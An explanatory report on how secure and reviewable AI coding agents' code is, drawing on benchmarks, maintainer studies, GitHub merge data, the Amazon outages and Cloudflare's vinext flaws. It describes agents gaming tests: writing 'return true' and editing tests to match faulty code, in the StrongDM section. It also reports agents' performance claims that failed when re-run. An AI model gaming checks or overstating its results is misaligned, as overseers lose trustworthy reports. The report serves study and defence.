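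Small reductions in the flaw rate per task therefore do little to make a whole application free of flaws. For nine in ten applications to be free of flaws, the rate would have to fall to about 0.5%, roughly a twentieth of the best rate in the replay.

### Benchmarks that test function and security together

The replay measured whether a flaw returned, but not whether the new feature worked. An agent can avoid every flaw by writing nothing useful, so several benchmarks now test the same code for both flaws and working features.

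Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from security flaws that programmers had written into open-source Python projects and later repaired. For each task, they took the code from before the repair and deleted the feature that contained the flaw. An AI model then wrote a request describing what the feature should do but not how to make it safe. The agent under test writes the feature again from this request. Functional tests check that it works, and hidden security tests from the original repair check that the flaw is gone. The researchers kept a task only if the old code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both.

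On the 186 tasks in SusVibes, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from May 2025, produced the most working code. Its code worked in 57.0% of tasks but was both working and secure in only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions had a security flaw. In one flawed solution, the agent rewrote a password check for the web framework Django. The safe version takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version returned immediately when there was none, so an attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames exist. A functional test would not detect the difference.

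*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a coding agent the same starting code that a programmer had when first introducing a flaw, and a similar request. Its 105 tasks in C and C++ all concern memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not. The researchers count a working solution as secure only if an attack program fails to exploit the original flaw and a Semgrep scan finds no new problems. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working code in 46.7% of tasks and working, secure code in 23.8%. The second figure is strict, because about half of the Semgrep warnings were false alarms in a sample that the researchers checked by hand.

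*BaxBench* (2025) tests whether models can write the server side of an application from a specification, without an existing codebase. The evaluators run functional tests and then attack the running program. The 392 tasks combine 28 kinds of application with 14 programming frameworks. In the 2025 results, 62% of the best model's solutions were wrong or vulnerable, and about half of all correct solutions were insecure.

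Scores on SusVibes and SecureVibeBench are most useful for comparing one model or harness with another. They don't show that agents write worse code than people, because the original programmers got every one of these tasks wrong the first time and would score zero. They also don't show how often an agent's everyday work contains a flaw, since most changes to a program are less sensitive than these.

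### Whether the gap is closing

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, runs an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks on new models as they appear. It tells the agents to follow good security practice, but not that the code was once vulnerable. The earlier results below are from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*; the June result is from Compagna (2026), *Claude Fable 5, take two*; and the September results are from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The last column is the secure score divided by the working score.

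| Tested in 2026 | Model and harness | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| April | GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Cursor | 72.6% | 29% | 40% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

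The share of working code that is also secure tripled between a model from May 2025 and those of September 2026. The gap between the share of all code that works and the share that is both working and secure barely changed, from 47.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 49.8 for Fable 5.1, because newer models also write more code that works. Someone who accepts any change that passes its functional tests is therefore less likely to get a security flaw than a year ago, but would still get one more often than not on tasks like these.

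The latest gains in the secure share are also small. Claude Opus 5, which led the ranking before Fable 5.1, had already reached 43.9%. Haynes notes that models from two companies, with different harnesses and training, scored within 1.4 points of each other, and suggests that the limit comes from the problem more than from any one model. But two results are weak evidence for a ceiling, and a better model could still make a larger gain.

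Functional tests don't show which working solutions are secure. Fable 5.1 produced 156 that worked, of which 67 were secure, and someone would have to examine all 156 to find those 67. Haynes estimates that the review would cost about $7,800, at half an hour per solution and $100 an hour, compared with $672 to run the model.

#### Memorised answers and different harnesses

The repairs behind these tasks are public, so a newer model may have memorized them in training. Endor Labs looks for solutions that reproduce details the agent could not have found in the project, such as a long comment copied word for word from the original repair, and treats them as failures. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that this correction lowered Opus 5's score from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%, so without it the older model would have come first. A rising score on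 a benchmark built from public code may partly reflect more memorization, and a company shouldn't expect that part of the gain to carry over to its private code.

Harnesses also complicate comparisons. In June, Fable 5 scored 19.0% for working and secure code in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. Compagna examined 13 tasks in which both harnesses produced working code but only Cursor's was secure, and found that Cursor's protections usually covered more of the places that needed them.

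In one task, the agent in Claude Code worked on a file store that must never let a user reach files outside its own folder. Its first version applied the check everywhere, including in the function that lists files, but Claude Code rejected the edit because the agent had not yet read the file it was changing. When the agent rewrote the code, it left the check out of the listing function. Each combination ran only once per task, and Cursor was serving a mix of Fable 5 variants at the time, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

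#### Results from other benchmarks

A newer academic benchmark gives less favourable results. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks of increasing size: filling in a missing function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The October 2026 results cover six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, given requests that did not mention security. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked, but the best model, Fable 5, wrote working and secure code in only 25.1% of tasks. Larger tasks did not make the code less secure, and models that took more steps did not do better.

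Memory can also lower a score. The researchers found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose Qwen3.8-Max model helped write the tasks but finished in the middle of the ranking.

Later results on BaxBench look better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a test in which the request didn't mention security. Of the 28 applications, 26 worked and 17 (61%) were also secure, compared with 38% for the best model in the 2025 results. The newer test used a single Python framework and the older one used 14 frameworks, so some of the improvement may come from an easier selection.

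Veracode's repeated tests show almost no progress. In its first report, Veracode (2025) found flaws in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55%. In 2026 the pass rate was 56%. Large, medium and small models all averaged between 51% and 53%, according to Veracode. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that models specialised for coding did no better than general ones.

The average includes many old or small models, so it can stay flat while the best ones improve. Endor Labs tests mostly the strongest models and finds progress among them. Still, six of the 11 models Veracode added in summer 2026 scored between 50% and 53%, so a company that picks a recent model for its price can't assume the model's code will be safer.

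### Weak models or incomplete requests

One explanation for these flaws is that models are not yet good enough at security, but later ones will be. The rise in Endor Labs' scores supports this, and newer models also seem to make better use of advice. But when Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of its solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they had it list the likely risks before coding, secure solutions rose to 14.5%, but working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

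In 2026, Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each request, asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max each gained about 16 points, with almost no loss of function. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point. The comparison with Claude 4 Sonnet is imperfect because the tasks differ and the baseline request in SusVibes already included a general reminder about security.

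Models also appear to have security knowledge that they don't use unless prompted. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a model analyses the risks of a task, then uses that analysis to write the code. In one Python test, 90.8% of the resulting code was safe, compared with 40.1% when the guidance named random weaknesses. On BaxBench, the method made code more secure but slightly less likely to work.

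The other explanation is that users never state the rules that would make a program safe, and no model can reliably guess them. The results by type of flaw are more informative here than the totals. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the six models together wrote working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts at tasks about memory safety, but in only 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address of the attacker's choosing, and 0.7% for information exposure. The sentence about security did little for those last two. A careful C programmer includes memory checks routinely, but has to know how the company will use the software to decide which data a page may reveal or which addresses a server may contact.

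Amplifying, which tested applications built by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, describes many security problems as decisions that nobody requested or reviewed, such as whether the login page slows down after repeated wrong passwords. The framework also mattered, with FastAPI applications scoring 92% to 96% and Next.js applications 73% to 75%. A company may therefore be able to prevent some flaws by choosing tools that are secure by default, without relying on each request to mention security.

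Stating the missing security rules reduces the flaws, but only to a degree. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) reports that generated server code passed 171 of 221 tests when the specification had no added security requirements. It passed 179 when the specification included requirements from a published OWASP standard, and 185 with a fuller set.

The requirements can also make a task harder to complete. In the *Security by Design* test on BaxBench, supplying security requirements raised the secure share of working applications from 65% to 86%, but the number that worked fell from 26 to 21, and the number both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. In two further runs with coding agents, the share again rose, but the number of working and secure applications fell slightly, from 16 to 15 and from 18 to 16. The samples are small, but a company that measured only the security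 of working code would have missed the drop in working applications.

Both explanations are partly right, because they apply to different flaws. Models have already learned many general rules, such as escaping text or hashing passwords, and a stronger model or a one-sentence instruction can make the code follow them more often. A good model can also infer that one customer should not download another's invoices. But it can't infer rules that depend on a company's own policy, such as whether a customer's outside accountant may see those invoices, or how long an employee who has left the customer's firm should keep access. Somebody at the company has to decide these rules, write them into the request, and add tests that fail when the code breaks them.

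## Why code that passes its tests is turned down in review

Suppose an agent builds the invoice button from the earlier example, and the button passes every test, including one that checks whose invoices it fetches. A reviewer may still reject the change. Tests show whether the code does what somebody expected of it, but a reviewer also has to decide whether the company should take on and maintain the code.

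The reviewer may know that the product already has a function for making spreadsheets and see that the agent has written a second one, which adds maintenance work. The agent may have changed a shared function to load a whole year of invoices, so the button works but the billing page, which uses the same function, slows down. The agent may also have reformatted 30 unrelated files, so the reviewer has to search for the few lines that matter. Or a colleague may already be replacing the invoice page, in which case nobody needs the button.

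These judgements take knowledge of code that the change does not touch. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories and found that 6.5% named an existing function, file or other item outside the change. In one case, an agent had edited a function's documentation, and the reviewer pointed out that people more often use a different version of the function, which was in a file the agent had not touched. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's automatic matching missed many such references. The odds of such a comment rose by 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in a repository, though the pattern was unclear among the largest repositories. Comments on human pull requests showed a similar pattern, so people's changes need this kind of correction too.

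### What maintainers made of working AI code

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study that compares test results with maintainers' reviews. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, which counts an AI model's solution as correct if it passes a set of tests. METR paid four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written pull requests as they would in their normal work. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. The pull requests covered 95 of the problems and came from GPT-5 and four Anthropic models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

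The maintainers also reviewed 47 merged pull requests that people had written to solve the same kind of problem. METR told them that some of the pull requests came from people, but not which ones.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though their own projects had merged all of them. They rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of these refusals probably came down to taste. METR treats the 68% as the best score that anyone could expect from these reviewers and divides each model's acceptance rate by it:

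adjusted rate = raw rate ÷ 0.68

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions, the model scores 0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 50%. The test scores are not corrected this way because all the human changes passed the tests. The division assumes that the reviewers were equally strict about good AI code and good human code.

After this adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers, down from 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests. The result was similar when METR counted a solution as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable, a bar that about 85% of the human changes cleared.

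The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person judged all the pytest changes and another judged all the Sphinx changes, so some of the difference between projects may come from how strict each reviewer was.

#### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainer chose a main reason for each rejection. Some solutions contained bugs or did not properly fix the problem, and some fixed it but broke other code. The tests had missed these faults. Other solutions worked but were poorly written, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards.

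The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing solutions. With Claude 4 Opus, poor quality was the only problem in many more solutions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

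METR does not present the gap as a limit on the models' abilities. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after comments, and METR expects better instructions would remove many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human changes. However, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

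Feedback does seem to save many changes from rejection. For *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) read through 60 pull requests that AI agents had opened on GitHub. In 32 of them, the agent revised its code to follow specific comments from reviewers, and maintainers merged 30 of those. They merged none of the ten in which the reviewer disagreed with the design. The figures somewhat overstate the effect of feedback, because the researchers counted a pull request as successful partly because it had moved towards what the reviewer wanted.

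#### Newer models and a stricter test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, and several generations have followed it. A forum post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, used METR's data to argue that models had not improved at programming for over a year, but acknowledged that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models. The data are too limited to support that argument. METR calls its evidence on the speed of improvement weak, and the difference in trend between test scores and maintainers' scores was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the best models of their time.

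The closest thing to a newer replication is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source maintainers built 150 tasks from 36 repositories, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers listed conditions a change must meet for them to accept it, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Scripts and AI graders check these conditions, including whether the agent changed only the files it needed to and whether its new tests fail on the old, faulty code, as they should.

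One task asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints every warning in a C++ program. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, along these lines:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This deletes your settings.\n"
              << "You cannot undo it.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the opening line through it:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This deletes your settings.\n";
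std::cerr << "You cannot undo it.\n";
```

Both versions currently print the same text, and so get the same test results, because `LOG_WARNING()` writes to `std::cerr`, the standard error channel. If someone later changes the function to write to a file, the second version will write half of each warning to the file and print the rest on the screen.

In the June 2026 results, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* covers a later revision but also takes its results from Cognition. The scores show that a much newer model than those METR tested still wrote working code that a maintainer would refuse. They can't be used to measure how much of the gap METR found remains, because the maintainers chose hard tasks, nobody reports how human programmers would score, and the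 June results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

### What happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub

The AIDev dataset records which pull requests from AI coding agents GitHub maintainers accepted or turned down. Most studies use its requests from popular repositories (at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), which agents opened in the first seven months of 2025. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) counts merged requests as a share of all 33,596, including those still awaiting a decision. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the undecided ones and compares the agents' requests with ones from people.

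| Author | Merged, of all requests | Merged, of decided requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| People | – | 82.6% |

The ranking is a poor guide to which agent writes the best code. Codex accounts for about two-thirds of the pull requests and Claude Code for only 459, and people use the agents for different projects and tasks. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes but 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development? (2026)* uses a statistical model that adjusts for differences between repositories. That model ranked Devin last, with a 43% chance of a merge.

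#### Reasons for rejection

Ehsani and colleagues also drew 600 rejected requests at random and read them to find the main reason each was rejected. Thirty-eight were no longer available on GitHub, which left 562.

| Main reason | Requests | Share of 562 |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful response from a person | 228 | 40.6% |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | 25.3% |
| Failed the project's automatic build or tests | 99 | 17.6% |
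| Wrong or incomplete code | 34 | 6.0% |
| Unwanted feature or excessive change | 24 | 4.3% |
| Set-up files only, poor description or wrong branch | 22 | 3.9% |
| Ignored instructions or had licence problems | 13 | 2.3% |

Only 133 of the 562 (23.7%) had a visible fault in the code. Automatic checks had already caught 99 of those, and a person found the code wrong or incomplete in the other 34. The rest may not have been good code, since nobody recorded an opinion on the largest group.

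Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, studied 353 rejected pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars, excluding those with no human comments. Of these, 126 (35.7%) showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) were rejected for reasons unrelated to code quality, such as being duplicates, test submissions or changes that newer work had replaced. The other 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason for rejection. Clear failures accounted for 47.8% of Codex's rejections but only 24.2% of Devin's.

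Maintainers also often reject people's requests without giving a reason. Nakashima and colleagues sampled 109 rejected requests from each of five agents and 109 from people, and found no stated reason for 69.0% of the agents' requests and 62.4% of the people's. Their study also suggests that agents' requests are more likely to be rejected for being too large to review. This happened to eight of the 545 agent requests, seven of them from Claude Code, and to none of the human ones. That is weak evidence by itself, because even if people's requests failed for this reason equally often, a sample of 109 would contain no such failures about a fifth of the time. But Ehsani and colleagues, as well as Nachuma and Zibran, found across tens of thousands of requests that maintainers were less likely to merge larger changes.

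### Why companies differ from public projects

Anyone can send a change to a public project, often without asking whether the project wants it, and the maintainers, many of them volunteers, don't have to reply. Some of the pull requests in Nakashima and colleagues' sample were experiments never meant to be merged. In a company, a change normally starts from an agreed request, and the author can ask the reviewer directly for an answer. Duplicates, unwanted features and a lack of replies should therefore explain fewer rejections in companies than in public projects, unless employees start using agents to build things that nobody has agreed to.

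A company reviewer may also find it harder to reject code than a volunteer maintainer would, because the author is a colleague, perhaps with a deadline, and the company has already paid for the work. But some companies must prove separation of duties to an auditor, which volunteer projects don't have to do.

For these reasons, a company can learn little from public merge rates about how its own reviewers will respond to agents. The reasons for rejection that METR found probably carry over better, since bugs, damage to other code and disregard for local conventions cause trouble anywhere. Reviewers will differ in how strictly they apply those standards, because scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest are mature projects that many other programs depend on, while a company may accept rougher work in an internal tool. In Chen and Stratton's company records, more changes needed revision after firms adopted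 agents, which is consistent with METR's results.

### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose ten engineers can each spend five hours a week on review and need 30 minutes to read a change. They can read 100 changes a week, so 80 is a comfortable load. If agents raise the number of changes by 25%, to 100, the engineers have no time to spare. If the changes also get longer and take 36 minutes each, reading them all takes 60 hours a week. The engineers have 50, so ten hours' worth of changes goes unread. These numbers are invented, but respondents to the LeadDev survey reported growth in both the number and the size of pull requests.

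The team then has to let the queue grow, read less carefully, or merge some changes that nobody has read. The public record suggests that many projects have chosen to read less. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 merged requests and found that 288 (79.1%) showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for a change or edited the code. The share was 165 of 167 for Codex and 11 of 49 for Copilot. A careful reviewer who approves a good change leaves the same record, so this does not prove that nobody read them. But Nachuma and Zibran found that half of Codex's decided requests were decided in under an hour, compared with a median of nine hours for Devin and 13 for Copilot. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues which found that most agent pull requests receive no human review.

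Farrag notes that a repository's regular developers open many of its agent pull requests from their own accounts. A developer who merges such a request at once may have checked the change before opening it, or may have accepted it without reading it, as Karpathy described. GitHub's records look the same either way. The involvement of these developers may also explain how Codex could have a higher merge rate than people.

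#### What slips through

Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 agent pull requests that claimed to make a program faster, and re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged, to check the claims. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests did not cover. In one merged request, Devin claimed to have cut the time for a calculation in the scheduling program Cal.com from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Two maintainers looked at the change and one merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened the request, but nobody reported repeating the measurement.

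Maintainers still screened out some weak requests. Qi and colleagues also re-ran 23 rejected requests, and the claimed speed-up held in only six. The rejected and merged groups are not strictly comparable, because the researchers chose them by different rules. An agent's track record in a repository predicted a merge better than the content of the fix did. As that record improved, the acceptance rate for the agent's fixes rose from between 31% and 37% to 70%. Willison worried about the same reliance on track record in his own work.

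Reviewers can't focus only on the changes that look risky. *Who Finishes the Job? (2026)* follows 6,774 merged agent pull requests and finds that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human changes in the same repositories. When they were merged, the ones that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others. The clearest warning sign was the number of commits in a change.

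Research from before coding agents also links rushed or incomplete review to worse software. Farrag's survey of this work reports that reviewers' workload is associated with the quality of their reviews, that their comments become less useful as a change touches more files, and that components with low review coverage have more defects after release. These are associations, and difficult code may cause both the weaker review and the defects.

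A company can't rely on reading code alone, since few reviewers would spot a fault that depends on a rare pattern of traffic. Such a fault was a cause of the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026, according to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026) by the software consultant Chris Woodruff. In July, Microsoft had released a fix for its gateway servers with a bug that locked them up only under a certain kind of load, and the bug remained in live service for over three months. Woodruff believes that people had written and reviewed this software in the traditional way, and he worries about what will happen as companies review less.

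### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week. During one of them, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, told staff that its availability had "not been good recently" and asked them to attend a weekly meeting that would examine the causes.

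The Financial Times obtained the email and a briefing note for the meeting, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarises its report. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each fault affected a lot of the site, and linked them to changes made with the help of generative AI. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change, a rule Fortune (2026) also reported.

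Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that someone deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. In documents that CNBC obtained, Treadwell wrote that the company had not fully established good practices for using generative AI, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

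Amazon rejects much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of a new approval requirement for engineers using AI are false. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI and blames its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread so widely. It also says that the incidents did not involve AWS, its cloud business, and that the Financial Times has corrected some of its claims.

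The two accounts conflict less over the causes than over the sign-off rule. A change an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice ordinarily counts as AI-assisted, even if the engineer wrote every line, so the phrase in the note could cover the incident that Amazon describes. But one incident is not a trend, and Amazon says there was only one. As for the rule, either the Financial Times misread the note, or Amazon dropped or never carried out the plan, or Amazon used "new approval requirements" in a narrow sense in its denial. The published evidence does not settle which. The case is therefore poor evidence that AI-written code caused the outages, and it is uncertain whether Amazon ever enforced a sign-off rule.

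Such a rule would have added to the work of senior engineers, who are already short of time, and it would have depended on engineers admitting that they used AI. A senior reviewer might have caught the wiki error, but only if they knew the page was out of date. Amazon's own diagnosis suggests instead limiting how far any one mistake can spread, whether a person or an AI made it.

Amazon's top security engineer later made a broader case against relying on approval, arguing that human oversight of AI breaks down under repetition because people are "not terribly consistent" (Hembree, 2026, *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*). An engineer may give the fiftieth approval of the day far less thought than the first.

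By the autumn, Amazon had revised its guideline for software engineers to put the outcome of their work above the tools they use, as Terkowitz (2026) announced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. According to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, the guideline puts results for customers above how much AI an engineer uses. Two weeks after the announcement, Amazon released AWS Emulator, which imitates its cloud services on a developer's own computer. Goldberg (2026), in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, says that thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of it. A company that builds software this way would need a great many senior engineers if they had to approve every change by hand.

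## Checks that stand in for reading every line

Some teams have stopped trying to read the code their agents write and rely on other checks instead. There is a serious argument that their software can be as safe as software whose code people have read.

The argument for automatic checks is that human reviewers tire and often understand only part of the code, while an automatic check applies the same standard to every change and can try millions of inputs. When a flaw gets through, the team can add a check for it that covers every later change. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) writes that he would rather have an AI model prove its code correct than have people review it, and that with such a proof he would choose the AI's code over a programmer's.

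No single check has to catch everything, as long as the flaws that pass one check fail another.

| Check | What it examines | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners before release | Source code, passwords, packages, published files | Rules specific to the product |
| Hidden scenarios | What the running program does for a user | Misuse that nobody wrote a scenario for |
| A second AI model | The change and the code around it | Mistakes that both models make |
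| Staged release | Errors and speed under real traffic | Harm that causes no errors |
| Machine-checked proof | Every input within stated limits | Properties that nobody stated |

### Gates before release

A gate is an automatic check that blocks any change or release that fails it, and many companies already use several. Static analysis tools such as Semgrep and CodeQL can find flaws such as a visitor's text going straight into a database command. Secret scanners such as GitLeaks look for strings shaped like passwords or keys, and dependency scanners such as npm audit compare the project's packages with lists of published vulnerabilities. These tools follow fixed rules, so an agent's plausible explanation of its code doesn't change their results.

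None of these checks inspects the finished package that a company publishes, where the Claude Code leak happened. Xie built VibeGuard to run after the software is built and before it is published. It looks for passwords, private files, missing exclusion rules, packages without a fixed version, and source maps that contain the original code. By default it blocks publication if it finds any critical or high-severity problem, or more than five medium ones. A check when the developer saved the code would have missed the leak because the source map did not exist until the build.

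Xie tested VibeGuard on eight small made-up projects, seven of them with planted flaws. The tool blocked those seven and passed the clean one. It made 17 correct detections and two false ones, and missed no flaws. Xie treats the perfect detection rate as an upper limit, since real projects contain subtler flaws. The tool covers only JavaScript and Python packages.

Scanners are weakest at detecting the kind of flaw that was most common in the audit of 200 applications. A scanner can detect that the invoice button builds a database command unsafely, but it can't detect that the button gives one customer another's invoices, because the code that fetches the wrong invoices looks much like the code that fetches the right ones.

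A company can partly solve this by writing its own automatic checks. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI did this for a product written entirely by agents. Code in each business area may depend on other code only in a fixed order, and a check rejects any change that breaks this rule. The error message includes instructions for the agent to fix the code. The invoicing firm could similarly reject any change that reads invoices except through one shared function, which returns only the current customer's invoices. An engineer would then have to read that function closely, but not every feature that uses it.

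### Scenarios the coding agent cannot see

StrongDM sells software that controls who can reach a company's servers and databases. In July 2025 it set up a three-person AI team that adopted rules against people writing or reviewing code. Willison (2026), who saw a demonstration, places the team at a level of automation known as the "Dark Factory", after factories that need no lights because only robots work there.

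*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) explains how the team checks its software. McCarthy, the company's technology chief, had seen that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 could work on code for long periods without its errors piling up. But the agents took shortcuts. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing `return true`, which does nothing useful. An agent that can edit the tests can also change one to match faulty code.

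The team therefore wrote scenarios, descriptions of what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. An AI model judges the results, since many outcomes have no single right answer. The team's measure is

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs

To run enough scenarios, the team built working copies of outside services its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. It can now run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services.

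Like ordinary tests, scenarios can miss problems they don't cover. Satisfaction can reach 100% while the invoice button leaks data if no scenario has one customer ask for another's invoices. An average is also a poor measure of security. If one run in a thousand exposes a customer's records, the score is 99.9%, but an attacker can repeat the request until it works.

McCarthy gives no defect figures, so the account shows that a team can build software this way but not how safe the result is. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* finds this approach striking for a company that sells security products, and argues that existing regulation is not ready for software whose code no person has examined.

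### Cloudflare's replacement for Next.js

Vercel maintains Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. In February 2026 Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at the internet company Cloudflare, used Claude to build a replacement called vinext in under a week, for about $1,100. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes a simple routine. Claude received a task and wrote the code and the tests. If the tests passed, the change was merged. If they failed, Claude received the error output and tried again. AI agents reviewed the pull requests, and other agents dealt with the review comments.

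The project suited this method unusually well. Next.js has extensive documentation and thousands of tests, some of which Cloudflare copied. Vinext had more than 1,700 unit tests and 380 browser tests when Cloudflare announced it. Faulkner made the design decisions and regularly corrected the AI. In the announcement, Cloudflare called vinext experimental and advised caution, but said customers were already running it in production, including on a test version of a US government site.

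Within days, outsiders reported serious flaws. Vercel's chief executive, posting as @rauchg, announced seven, two of them critical. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) describes an overnight scan with the company's AI security tool that produced 45 findings. A researcher confirmed 24 by hand, including four critical ones. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) reports another way around login checks. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, and Hacktron and Sanglé-Ferrière's company both sell AI code checking, but Hacktron published working demonstrations and Cloudflare fixed the flaws.

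The tests for vinext missed a fault that could show one user's data to another, because they sent one request at a time. A web server handles many requests at once and must keep their data apart. On Cloudflare's own platform, vinext's method for doing this was not available, so the code fell back on one storage location that all requests shared. If Alice's request stored her login details there and then waited for the database, Bob's request could replace them with his. When Alice's request resumed, it would read Bob's details and could show her his data.

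**A login check that reads the wrong address.** Web addresses can contain codes for characters: `%61` stands for the letter "a" and `%25` for the percent sign. A site might require a login for every address that starts with `/admin`. On vinext, an attacker could get past that rule with a double code:

```
/%2561dmin    the attacker's request
/%61dmin      after the first decoding: the login check runs here
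/admin        after the second decoding: the server sends the page
```

The login check found no `/admin` in the half-decoded address and let the request through. Each piece of code worked correctly by itself, but the pieces used different versions of the address.

In a third case, vinext saved one user's response and sent it to everyone who requested the same address. Next.js avoids this by treating requests that carry login details separately. According to Hacktron, developers added that rule after problems in live use, and neither the Next.js documentation nor its tests mention it. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing, says such knowledge was "earned through pain" and was never in a specification. An agent's code can therefore pass every test of the original program and still lack some of its protections.

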